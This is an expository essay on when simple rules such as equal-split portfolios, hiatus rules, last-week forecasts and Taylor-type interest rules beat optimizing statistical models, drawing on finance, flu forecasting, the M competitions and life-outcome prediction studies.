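The 1/N rule splits money equally among N assets and uses no past returns. An investor who uses mean-variance optimization, the method that won Markowitz a Nobel Prize, looks for the mix with the best trade-off between expected return and variance. This requires estimating an average return and a variance for every asset, and a covariance (how far two returns move together) for every pair. That makes 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50.

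*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 1/N with 14 optimizing models on seven financial datasets. The models included the basic mean-variance method, Bayesian versions designed to handle estimation error, and versions that ruled out short sales, which are bets that a price will fall. According to *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?* (Gigerenzer and Sturm, 2011), each model used ten years of data to choose a portfolio for the following month. The researchers then moved the window forward by a month and repeated the process until the data ran out.

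They used three measures. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the risky one. Turnover is the amount of trading a strategy requires. None of the 14 models consistently beat 1/N on any of these measures. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Fast and frugal forecasting*, report that an optimizing model had a significantly better Sharpe ratio than 1/N in only 6 of 72 comparisons, and a significantly better certainty equivalent in 2 of 72.

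These counts don't mean 1/N won the other comparisons. It ranked first on the certainty equivalent and second on turnover, but fifth on the Sharpe ratio. Monthly returns are also so noisy that a statistical test can easily miss a real difference between two strategies.

The same noise causes the optimizers to lose. Suppose a fund's annual return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. After ten years, its average past return typically misses the true average by 20/√10, or about 6 points. An error that large can easily make a mediocre fund look like the best one, and an optimizer will put more money into it. Reducing the error to 1 point would take 400 years of data, provided the fund's prospects never changed.

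Using figures typical of the U.S. stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic mean-variance method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. More sophisticated versions needed only moderately less data. Gigerenzer and Sturm conclude that an investor with 50 assets and less than 500 years of data should prefer 1/N to mean-variance optimization. That follows for the basic method under the study's assumptions, but it does not show that 1/N is better than every way of optimizing. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, calls the case for 1/N "a great story" that gets messier when one reads the academic literature.

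### Replies to the 1/N result

Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 in *In Defense of Optimization*. They blamed the short rolling windows, which lead an optimizer to favor assets that have done well lately. When they estimated expected returns from longer histories, or made rough but plausible assumptions about them, optimized portfolios usually beat 1/N. For example, an investor can assume that all assets have the same expected return and choose the mix with the least variance. She then needs to estimate only risk, and past data allow much more accurate estimates of risk than of average returns.

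This reply works better against the basic method than against the full set of models tested, since DeMiguel and colleagues had already included several minimum-variance models. A later replication also found that changing the lengths of the estimation window and holding period was not enough for the models to beat 1/N systematically.

Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek (2012) objected that the original test focused on portfolios with large estimation errors and extreme turnover. In their own tests, mean-variance optimization often beat 1/N, but trading costs could wipe out its advantage. They then proposed strategies that trade less. The simplest form of one, volatility timing, gives each asset a weight proportional to 1/variance. If one fund's returns have a standard deviation of 10% and another's 20%, the first has a quarter of the second's variance, so it gets 80% of the money. These strategies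 beat 1/N even with high trading costs. But volatility timing deliberately ignores both average returns and covariances, so it is a heuristic too. Its success suggests that it helps to use more information than 1/N does, but less than the basic mean-variance method does.

Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou (2011) combined the two approaches. They put part of the money into an optimized portfolio and split the rest equally, choosing the proportions to reduce the expected damage from estimation error. The combinations beat 1/N in most of their tests. The shopkeeper does much the same when she blends her assumption of 60 Saturday customers with the average of her counts.

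Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explain why the equal split is so hard to improve on. If a single common factor drives all returns, and the risks specific to each asset cancel out in a large portfolio, then 1/N approaches the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows. Adding an estimated portfolio helps mainly when there are few assets. With many assets, an investor needs another source of profit to improve on 1/N, such as a known pricing anomaly.

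Whether simple rules beat optimization varies by market. In tests on Chinese stocks, mean-variance optimization clearly outperformed 1/N, which puts an equal amount in each asset, when the number of assets was large. Trading costs removed almost all the profit from the unconstrained version, but the version without short sales stayed profitable.

### Spotting customers who have left

A company that mails catalogs wants to know which customers are still active. Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim (2008) found that managers usually use a hiatus rule, which classifies a customer as inactive if she has bought nothing for a certain number of months. They compared this rule with a statistical model called Pareto/NBD. The model assumes that each customer buys at random times, at her own steady rate, until she leaves for good. It estimates four numbers that describe how purchase and dropout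 rates vary across customers.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer report results for three companies. For a clothing retailer with 2,330 customers, the model learned from 40 weeks of purchases and predicted the next 40. The hiatus rule classified 83% of the customers correctly and the model 75%. For an airline the scores were 77% and 74%, and for an online music business both methods scored 77%. When each method used the cutoff that worked best for it, the rule was slightly ahead for all three companies.

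Managers with years of experience chose the hiatus without fitting it to the data. The clothing retailer's managers suggested 39 weeks, when the best choice would have been 40, and the airline's suggested nine months, when the best would have been a year. The best values would have classified less than 1% more of the customers correctly. The shopkeeper could do much worse by borrowing another business's hiatus. If she used 39 weeks, she would write off every customer who buys a coat each November two or three months before they came back.

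Goldstein and Gigerenzer attribute the rule's success to errors in estimating a model's parameters from small samples. That explanation seems incomplete for the clothing retailer, because 2,330 customers are a lot of data for estimating four parameters, even if each customer made few purchases. The model's assumptions may have been wrong. Customers can buy seasonally, or stop for a year and return, and more data would not correct a model that rules this out. A more flexible model might therefore have beaten the rule. Three companies are too few to tell how often managers' rules win, or in which industries.

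Wübben and von Wangenheim also tested a simple rule for predicting which customers would buy most often: the top 10% or 20% in the past would remain the top 10% or 20%. The rule beat Pareto/NBD and a simpler related model in nine of 12 comparisons. The statistical models did better at predicting customers' total purchases. Errors about individual customers can cancel out in a total, so a model that predicts individual purchases poorly may still forecast the total well.

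### Where the rules won and where they lost

In most of these contests, the optimizer had to estimate many quantities from few or noisy observations, and the outcome was hard to predict even with good estimates. The winning rules also used knowledge that did not come from the sample. Dawes relied on people who knew which predictors mattered and in which direction. The hiatus rule drew on managers' experience, and 1/N benefited from a preselected list of assets, such as funds for whole industries. An agent that picked its predictors or assets at random could not expect the same results.

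A contest to locate burglars' homes shows how the amount of data can decide which method wins. Brent Snook and colleagues used 11 methods to predict where each of 16 British burglars lived from the locations of his crimes. The simplest method picks the midpoint between the two crimes farthest apart. According to Goldstein and Gigerenzer, it had the smallest average error, 8.01 kilometers, although the next best method missed by only 8.07. It ranked first for four of the six series lengths tested, but dropped in the rankings when nine or ten crimes were available. With that many crimes, the errors of the best and worst methods differed by only 250 meters.

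Take-the-best lost more clearly on data about cars' fuel mileage, a larger set than most in these contests. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) compares several versions of the rule with logistic regression on four data sets. A probabilistic version beat regression on homelessness, professors' salaries and city populations. On mileage, regression was the best method at every sample size except the smallest.

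Rules can also fail because the cue they rely on stops working. One simple rule for forecasting a match is to pick the player or team that more people have heard of. For the men's singles at Wimbledon in 2003, a ranking of players by how many German amateur players recognized their names predicted 72% of matches correctly, compared with 69% for the official seedings. When other researchers repeated the test in 2005, amateurs' recognition predicted 68% correctly and the seedings 70%. In the 2004 European soccer championship, laypeople who went by recognition did worse than the average expert, and the experts did worse than the official world rankings. Few laypeople had recognized the team from Greece, which won the tournament.

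## Which kind of agent copes better when the environment keeps changing?

In many of the contests above, the optimizer caught up as it got more data. When the environment keeps changing, however, an agent has to discard some of what it has learned. How much it should discard depends on how fast the environment changes and how noisy the agent's observations are.

### How much of the past to use

Suppose the shopkeeper again wants to know her average number of Saturday customers. Individual counts still vary around the average with a standard deviation, σ, of 10. But the average now drifts up or down at random each week, with a typical step, d, of about 2 customers. She estimates the current average from her last m counts.

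Noise in the counts adds σ²/m to her expected squared error, as before. Drift adds more, because each count misses the steps that came after it. Nearly all of her m counts are older than the latest step, so she misses nearly all of that step, which adds about d². Only the oldest count comes before the earliest step, so she misses just 1/m of that one. The share she misses therefore runs evenly from about 1 down to about 0, and the average square of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Over m independent steps, this adds up to about m × d²/3:

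expected squared error ≈ σ²/m + m × d²/3

A longer memory reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

m = √3 × σ/d

With σ = 10 and d = 2, m is 8.7, so she should use her last nine counts, for an error of about 23. Using 25 counts gave an error of 4 when the average was constant, but now gives about 37. Using 100 counts gives 134, more than the 101 she would get from the latest count alone. She doesn't need to know σ and d exactly, since using anywhere from 6 to 13 counts keeps the error within 10% of the minimum.

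If observations are precise and change is fast, she should use only the latest observation. For example, suppose a supplier's quotes for wool typically miss the market price by $1, and the market price moves by about $2 a week. The formula gives 0.9, so she should rely only on the last quote.

A fixed rule can do worse than either. Suppose the shopkeeper's assumption of 60 customers is off by 1.5 today. Its expected squared error grows to 26 after six weeks of drift, already higher than the nine-count average's, and to 210 after a year.

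An optimizer that models the drift does best. With these numbers, it should move its estimate 18% of the way toward each new count. Its squared error in forecasting next Saturday's average is about 12% lower than the nine-count rule's. An optimizer that assumes nothing changes does poorly, because it gives a count from two years ago as much weight as last week's.

### Google Flu Trends and last week's figure

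Each Friday, the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of the previous week's doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. In 2008 Google developed Google Flu Trends, which estimated the current week's share from people's searches. According to *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on the following year, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

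Google Flu Trends had been fitted to winter flu seasons, and it missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google then expanded the model to about 160 variables. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than half. Google revised it twice more and shut it down in 2015.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with a recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the heuristic was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google's estimates by 0.38. Predicting zero every week would have been off by 1.80. Copying the figure from a year earlier was off by 0.73, so the heuristic succeeded because it used the latest figure, not just because it used a single one.

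The comparison slightly favored the heuristic because the researchers used the CDC's final figures, which come after weeks of revisions. When they repeated the test with first-release figures, the errors were 0.27 for the heuristic and 0.42 for Google. A regression on last week's figure did better than both, with an error of 0.24.

Adding a trend also helped. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, tested the formula

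forecast = last week + a × (last week − the week before)

The value of a that worked best on data from 2004 to 2007 was 0.44. With that value, the formula predicts 3.44% if the share rose from 2% to 3%. Its average error on the later data was 0.17, the lowest of the methods compared.

*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) defended the search data. Google had meant its estimates to supplement the CDC's reports, so Kandula and Shaman combined the two, using a random forest to correct each Google estimate in light of the previous three weeks. This cut the mean squared error by 44% over four seasons, and from 5.75 to 0.62 in 2012–13, Google's worst season. When they added the corrected estimates to a standard statistical model, its errors in forecasting one to four weeks ahead fell by about a fifth. The searches contained useful information, but Google made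 the mistake of using them without checking the results against the CDC's latest reports.

The CDC's annual flu forecasting challenge has also tested the recency heuristic against stronger methods. Its baseline is a version of the heuristic, with a range of likely values around last week's figure. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that only six models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 in the second. But the CDC also takes the median of the teams' forecasts, and this ensemble is much harder to beat. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026), the baseline scored 36% to 78% worse than the ensemble on national hospital admissions in three seasons.

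The median ignores how accurate each team has been. Frutos and colleagues tested whether giving more weight to teams that had done well in the last two, four or six weeks would help. In 2024–25, when admissions had several peaks and changed quickly, a weighted average with a two-week memory scored 20% better than the plain median, while one with a six-week memory scored only 2% better. In the steadier 2023–24 season, a weighted median did best with a six-week memory. The memory formula predicts this pattern. But the forecasters could not know in advance which kind of season they would get, and in 2022–23 the weighted averages scored two to four times worse than the plain median, and worse even than the baseline. The researchers suggest that the CDC keep the plain median until one weighting method proves consistently better.

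*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis et al., 2026) found that no type of model was consistently best over ten seasons, while the CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner et al., 2026) tested a heavily optimized system in the 2025–26 season. An AI wrote, tested and improved forecasting programs for flu, COVID-19 and the respiratory virus RSV, and the combined forecasts consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensembles in real time.

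### Forecasting after a sudden break

Some environments change abruptly rather than gradually. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that simple methods win forecasting competitions because they adapt to abrupt changes, not because they are simple. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, applies this argument to the flu results.

Suppose a housing development opens near the shop, and the average number of Saturday customers jumps from 60 to 80. A shopkeeper whose model was exactly right about every earlier Saturday will keep forecasting 60, which is 20 too low on average, until she notices the change. If she instead forecasts last Saturday's count, she will be 20 too low only once. After that her forecasts will center on 80, even if she has never heard of the new houses.

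This adaptability makes the forecast noisier. Last Saturday's count has its own random error, which doubles the variance of the forecast error from 100 to 200.

| Expected squared error | Forecast of 60 | Last Saturday's count |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 100 | 200 |
| First Saturday after the jump | 500 | 600 |
| Later Saturdays, until she notices | 500 | 200 |

If she takes nine weeks to notice a jump of this size, forecasting from the last count does better than the model only when jumps come more often than once every 32 weeks. If the jumps are smaller than 10 customers, the model does better even while it is wrong. Similarly, in simulations in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, using last-value forecasts when there was no break reduced accuracy.

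The other forecast failed because it had a fixed average built into it, and a simple rule can have the same flaw. "Always expect 60", for example, never adapts. The recency heuristic also fails when growth is steady. If an epidemic doubles every week, last week's figure is always half of this week's. Castle notes that a highly complex method combining a neural network with traditional data smoothing won M4, a large forecasting competition. She recommends building adaptability into big-data models instead of abandoning them.

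She also argues that big models need not overfit. If a researcher tests 10,000 irrelevant variables and each has a one in 10,000 chance of passing, about one will survive. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reply that Google cut 50 million queries down to 45 variables and its model still failed. Strict selection removes patterns that were never real, but it can't help when a real pattern ends, such as flu arriving only in winter.

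The better approach therefore depends on how often the environment shifts. In a review cited by Katsikopoulos and colleagues, William Sherden found that economists' forecasts beat simple heuristics on stable quantities such as government spending, did worse on volatile ones such as interest rates, and did about equally well on economic growth.

### Interest-rate rules when the model is wrong

Central banks have to act on their forecasts as well as make them. They raise interest rates to slow inflation and lower them to support a weak economy. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule for setting the rate, in percent:

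interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds the level it can sustain. If inflation is 4% and output is 1% above that level, the rule sets the rate at 7.5%.

An optimizing central bank would use a full model of the economy to choose the policy with the lowest expected loss, a weighted sum of the squared deviations of inflation, output and interest rates from their desired levels. In *Simple and Robust Rules for Monetary Policy*, Taylor and Williams (2010) compare this policy with a simple rule in the Federal Reserve's own large model. The rule uses only inflation, the output gap and the previous interest rate. For a bank that cares equally about inflation and output, the standard deviations of both are less than 0.1 percentage points higher under the simple rule. So the optimizer gains very little even if its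 model is exactly right.

An optimal policy can lose much more than a simple rule if the model behind it is wrong. In one test that Taylor and Williams describe, Athanasios Orphanides and Williams calculated the optimal policy for an economy in which people forecast as well as the model does. They then tried it in economies where people form expectations by learning from past data. The optimal policy performed sharply worse there, while two simple rules still performed well. A simple rule may also be easier for the public to understand and rely on.

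Rules can be overfitted to a model too. The economists Julio Rotemberg and Michael Woodford proposed an interest-rate rule that hardly responded to output, and it was one of five compared across nine models. Among the three rules that built on the previous interest rate, theirs stabilized output best only in their own model.

Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty*, ran a similar test with four models. They favored first-difference rules, which tell the bank how much to change the rate instead of what level to set:

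new rate = old rate + α × (inflation − target) + β × output gap

A rule of this kind designed for one model came very close to the best possible performance in each of the other three. More complicated rules could be tuned to one model but typically did poorly in the others.

But these models all assumed that people anticipate what the bank will do. Later researchers included a model in which people don't, and in which rate changes take effect slowly. In that model, a bank that always builds on its previous rate keeps raising it after it should have stopped, and the economy can swing more and more widely. So a rule that is robust across one set of models can still fail outside it. When Andrew Levin and Williams searched for a rule that would do well on average across three models, including this one, the best rule carried over no more than 70% of the previous rate. Its response to output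 wasn't ideal for any of the models but did little harm in each.

Levin and Williams used optimization to find that rule, but they optimized over several models instead of one. Optimizers can also protect themselves in other ways. Ilbas, Røisland and Sveen (2012) added a penalty to the bank's loss for departing from a simple rule, and found that this could prevent disastrous outcomes when the model was wrong. Taylor and Williams point out that the same optimal policy can be written as many different formulas, which may perform differently in another model. Nobody knows whether some untested version would be as robust as the simple rules.

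Taylor's rule can also go out of date. It assumes that the economy is in balance when the interest rate is 2 percentage points above inflation. If that figure falls to 0.5, the rule will set the rate 1.5 points too high even when inflation is on target and output is normal. A first-difference rule avoids this error because it doesn't use the figure, just as a last-value forecast doesn't use an outdated average. According to Taylor and Williams, the best rule relies more on the previous interest rate and on changes in unemployment, rather than its level, when such background quantities vary more.

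In a deep slump, Taylor's rule can also prescribe an interest rate too low for central banks to set. With zero inflation and output 6% too low, the rule gives a rate of −2%. Central banks can't go far below zero, because people can hold cash instead. Researchers have proposed amendments, such as keeping the rate low for longer afterward.

### Forgetting and settling for enough

Whatever the shopkeeper forecasts, she sees how many customers come in. In other problems, an agent learns only about the option it chooses. Researchers call these bandit problems, after "one-armed bandits", a nickname for slot machines, because a gambler learns nothing about the machines she doesn't play.

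Suppose the shopkeeper has two window displays. For 100 weeks the first has earned $800 a week, and she knows from earlier trials that the second earns $600. Then tastes change and the first display's earnings drop to $500. If she judges it by its average over all weeks, she will need more than 200 weeks to see that it now earns less than the second. If she averages only the last nine weeks, she will see this in the seventh week after the change.

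Forgetting costs her money here, which it didn't with the customer counts. Her results for the second display also expire, so she has to try it again every nine weeks. While the first display is still better, each trial costs her $200, which averages about $22 a week.

An agent with many options has to decide when to stop looking for a better one. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, picks each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. If there are countless options, the best is almost certainly one the algorithm hasn't tried, so it keeps experimenting. In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2022), Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy modified the algorithm to look for a good-enough option instead, and showed that the benefit can be arbitrarily large. In their problem the payoffs stay fixed, but the agent values early payoffs more than late ones.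 Change has a similar effect, because it limits how long a discovery stays useful.

Suppose the shopkeeper can invent as many displays as she likes. Each earns a fixed weekly amount, equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, until tastes change and all the amounts are redrawn. Tastes change every N weeks on average, with the same chance each week. She tries a new display each week until one meets her aspiration level, then keeps it until tastes change.

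As with Simon's house seller, her best aspiration level equals what she can expect from searching further. Here that is the long-run average she earns by using it, which works out to

$1,000 × √N/(1 + √N)

If tastes change every 100 weeks, she should hold out for a display that earns at least $909 a week. If they change every nine weeks, she should accept one that earns $750, and she will average $750 a week. Holding out for $909 would then bring her only $691. If she never stopped searching, she would average $500, the same as if she kept the first display she tried.

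An optimizer that knew how often tastes change would calculate the same $750. The shopkeeper can get close without that information by keeping any display that beats her own average so far. If she starts with an aspiration level of $500, she will average $700. If she then raises it to $700, she will average $747. She should base her aspiration level on recent weeks only, so that it comes down if tastes start to change faster.

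## Do more data and computing power remove the advantage of simple rules?

Many of the optimizers in the earlier contests lost because they had too few observations, and some of those contests took place when computers were far slower than they are now. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) gives a reason to expect such defeats to be temporary. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation, mainly search and learning, win in the end by a large margin. Researchers who build human knowledge into a program often get better results at first, but the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, and eventually a general method does better.

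If Sutton is right, many successful heuristics are at risk, because they depended on human knowledge, as Dawes's models and the hiatus rule did.

### Why computation wins at chess

Simon's satisficing approach to chess needed fewer than 100 lines of play. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second. Sutton recalls that Deep Blue's win dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to give their programs a human understanding of the game. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. It then won all 100 games against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

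Chess and Go are not small worlds in Savage's sense, so the programs could not work out the best move. They chose the move their model rated highest, which was enough to beat opponents who relied on experience and rules of thumb.

In games like these, programmers can use computing power to produce data. The rules never change and a computer can easily check who won, so a program can play as many practice games as its owner can pay for. More games reduce variance, and a more flexible model reduces bias. The rules also add no noise, because the same moves always lead to the same position. But a faster computer can't give the shopkeeper more Saturdays to learn from or remove the noise from next Saturday's customer count.

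### Forecasting competitions from M3 to M5

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has compared simple and complex forecasting methods since the 1970s, mostly through open contests called the M competitions. Two simple methods serve as benchmarks. The naive forecast is the recency heuristic, sometimes adjusted for the season. Exponential smoothing moves the forecast a fixed fraction of the way toward each new observation. If the fraction is 20%, a forecast of 60 customers becomes 62 after a Saturday with 70.

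*The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that simple methods were at least as accurate as sophisticated ones in a 1979 study and in the first two M forecasting competitions. A simple method also did best in M3, whose results came out in 2000. The method, Theta, combines exponential smoothing with a straight trend line. Its average error was about 13%, compared with 14% for Box-Jenkins, a more sophisticated statistical method, and 15.5% for the seasonally adjusted naive forecast.

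In the M4 forecasting competition, 49 entrants forecast 100,000 time series, and a complex method won. Slawek Smyl of Uber combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and his error was 9.4% lower than that of Comb, a benchmark that averages three simple methods. Only 16 entries beat Comb. Of the six entrants that used machine learning without any traditional statistical method, none beat Comb and only one beat the naive forecast, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions to the theory and practice of forecasting*. The winner therefore added computation to an old rule, exponential smoothing, rather than replacing it.

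A complex method took the lead in M4, which was a bigger change than the gain in accuracy. The winner improved on the naive forecast by 19.3%, which Makridakis and Petropoulos call impressive, but Theta's error in M3 was already about 16% below the naive forecast's.

The extra accuracy required much more computing. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) reports that the naive method took 12 seconds to forecast all the series, while the top two methods took 6 and 32 days. Six days is about five seconds per series, which few companies would find too expensive.

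The optimizers had much richer data in M5. Walmart supplied more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten stores, plus prices and a calendar of holidays and other events. Teams had to forecast the next 28 days for individual products, for departments and stores, and for the total. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, report that YeonJun Im, an undergraduate at a South Korean university, won. He built 220 models out of decision trees and averaged six of them for each series. His error was 22.4% lower than that of the best simple benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing.

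Only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat exponential smoothing, and more than half lost to the naive forecast. Another 257 teams ran into the selection problem. They had produced a forecast that would have beaten exponential smoothing but chose a different one as their final entry, probably because their own tests had misled them.

The top 50 teams reduced the error by an average of 40% for total sales, but by only 3% for single products. Noise can explain much of the difference. Suppose 10,000 products each sell one unit a day on average, with a standard deviation of one unit. For a single product, the noise is as large as the average. If the products vary independently, total sales average 10,000 units with a standard deviation of only 100, or 1%. Most of the remaining error in forecasting the total comes from misjudging weekends, holidays and trends, which a better model can correct.

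Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, points out that Im's forecasts beat exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of the series. On 19.3%, exponential smoothing beat all five prizewinners. Kolassa suspects that the simple method did so well because Walmart keeps its prices steady and runs few promotions. A complex model would have more to learn from at a store with frequent promotions, so optimizers may gain more there than they did in M5.

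He also doubts that small gains in accuracy are worth much to a store. If the shelf is empty and the product comes in packs of eight, the manager will order one pack whether the forecast is four or six. And he warns that contests encourage gambling. A team that finishes 50th gets no less than one that finishes 20th, so it has reason to submit a more extreme forecast that might reach the top ten. Some losing teams might have been more accurate if they had aimed only for accuracy.

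### Why the stock market was different

M6 tested forecasts of financial markets instead of store sales. In each of 12 four-week periods starting in March 2022, teams estimated the chance that each of 100 stocks and funds, ranked by return, would land in the top fifth, the second fifth, and so on. They also chose a portfolio. The simple forecast gave every fifth a 20% chance, and the simple portfolio split the money equally, as 1/N does.

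*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 beat the simple forecast, 47 beat the simple portfolio, and 11 beat both. The table compares these results with those of M4 and M5.

| Contest | Simple benchmark | Best result | Entrants that did not beat the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | Average of three simple methods | 9.4% lower error | 67% |
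| M5 | Exponential smoothing | 22.4% lower error | 92.5% |
| M6 forecasts | Equal chances | About 2% lower error | 77% |
| M6 portfolios | Equal split | Return of about 30%, against 0.5% | 71% |

The M6 scoring rule penalized overconfidence. A perfect forecast scored 0 and the simple forecast scored 0.16. A team that was certain a stock would finish in the top fifth would score 0 if it was right and an average of 0.5 if it was wrong, assuming the other four fifths were equally likely. It would have to be right 68% of the time to match the simple forecast. Even the 38 teams that beat the simple forecast were overconfident. When they gave an outcome more than a 30% chance, it happened less often than they predicted.

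The portfolios varied much more. Some teams earned about 30% over the year and one lost 46%, while the average team lost about 3%. But these differences may have been mostly luck. *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) tested whether the spread in risk-adjusted returns could have come from teams with the same expected performance, and found that it could. Teams that forecast well also did no better as investors, with a correlation of only 0.04 between the two scores.

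A later study, *Single-stage portfolio optimization with automated machine learning for M6* (2025), was more favorable to optimizers. Its method chooses the portfolio directly, without separate forecasting steps that can go wrong. The study reports a 9.5% return on the M6 data, far more than the equal split. However, the method's designers tested it after the year was over, and 16 of the teams that had invested in real time earned more relative to their risk. One year of returns is also too little to show whether the method would keep beating the equal split.

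Complex methods could gain much more in M5 than in M6 because shoppers don't react to a retailer's forecast. More people shop on weekends whether or not Walmart expects them. But when investors see that a stock is likely to rise, they buy it, which pushes up the price and removes the opportunity. Makridakis and colleagues give the example of Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, which grew much faster than the S&P 500 stock index from 1965 to 2002 but no faster from 2003 to 2022. They suggest that imitators and the growing size of his portfolio both contributed. A retailer can therefore gain from a better forecasting model even if every other retailer has it, while an investor needs information or computing power that competitors lack.

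### Predicting how people's lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge tested optimizers on a problem with many variables and relatively few cases. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave 160 teams of researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 American families, nearly all measured between a child's birth and age nine (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. They were given the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the other half.

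The organizers measured accuracy by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect prediction has an R² of 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average for every child.

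The simple benchmark used four variables that an expert had selected. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or a closely related measure, at age nine. This model did only slightly worse than the best entry and beat many of the others. The comparison also slightly favors the complex methods because it uses the entry that turned out best, and someone choosing in advance might have picked a worse one.

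*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews with 40 of the families to investigate why the predictions were so poor. It divides the squared error into two parts. Learning error comes from estimating the average outcome for each type of family badly, so it corresponds to bias and variance in the earlier formula. Irreducible error corresponds to noise and remains even if the model gets every average right, because families that look identical in the data can turn out differently.

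One boy, whom the researchers call Charles, had a grade average of 1.75 when the best model predicted 3.15. That term, he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother then made him work upstairs, and his grades recovered. No amount of computing power could have revealed this, because the data ended when he was nine. The interviewers also looked for a few extra questions that would have made the survey much more predictive, but found none.

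These stories cannot show how much of the error was irreducible, partly because the researchers chose many of the children because their grades had surprised the model. Learning error could also have been large, since the teams had grades for only 2,121 children to learn from. Even if every variable had been a yes-or-no answer, there would have been 2^12,942 possible combinations of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

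*Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?* (Sivak and Stulp, 2026) describes a Dutch contest that tested whether data on more people would improve predictions of who would have a child within three years. Participants could use records on the whole population of the Netherlands and a smaller survey that asked people whether they planned to have children. The accuracy of the more than 70 models was modest, and the survey gave slightly better predictions than the national records. Sivak and Stulp conclude that small samples are unlikely to be the main obstacle to prediction. But even the best models fell short of the limit that chance in conception and pregnancy sets on accuracy, so better data or methods could still improve them.

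In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the data behind the Fragile Families Challenge to train thousands of models for each of several hundred outcomes. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but even for the most predictable ones, the complex procedure was typically little better than a simple one. This answers the objection that the original challenge happened to pick six unusually difficult outcomes.

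### Gigerenzer's stable-world principle

Gigerenzer has proposed that complex algorithms do best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, while simple rules do better when the situation is uncertain or changing. He calls this the stable-world principle. Chess and Go fit it well, and so does M5, where shoppers mostly kept to familiar weekly patterns during the four test weeks. The failure of Google's flu model and the poor results of most M6 teams support his claim about uncertain or changing situations.

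The life-outcome results are harder to explain by changing conditions. The Fragile Families teams trained their models on some families and were scored on others from the same study, who had lived through the same years. Conditions did not change between training and testing, but complex models still barely beat a simple model with four variables. Noisy data and too few cases can make a simple rule nearly as good as a complex one even when conditions are stable.

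Other results count against the claim about unstable worlds. M4 included many economic and financial series, which are unstable, yet a complex method won. The AI-written programs that matched or beat the CDC's ensembles also succeeded in a changing environment. Optimizers can cope with change if their models adapt to it and they have enough recent data.

It may be more useful to ask how much of the simple rule's error a better model could remove than to ask whether the world is stable. If the expected squared error is 110, even a perfect model can reduce it by only 9% when noise accounts for 100 of it, but by 82% when noise accounts for 20. Change matters because it makes old observations less useful, which leaves the optimizer with less data. But an agent usually can't measure the noise in advance, so it has to try a better model and see whether the error falls.

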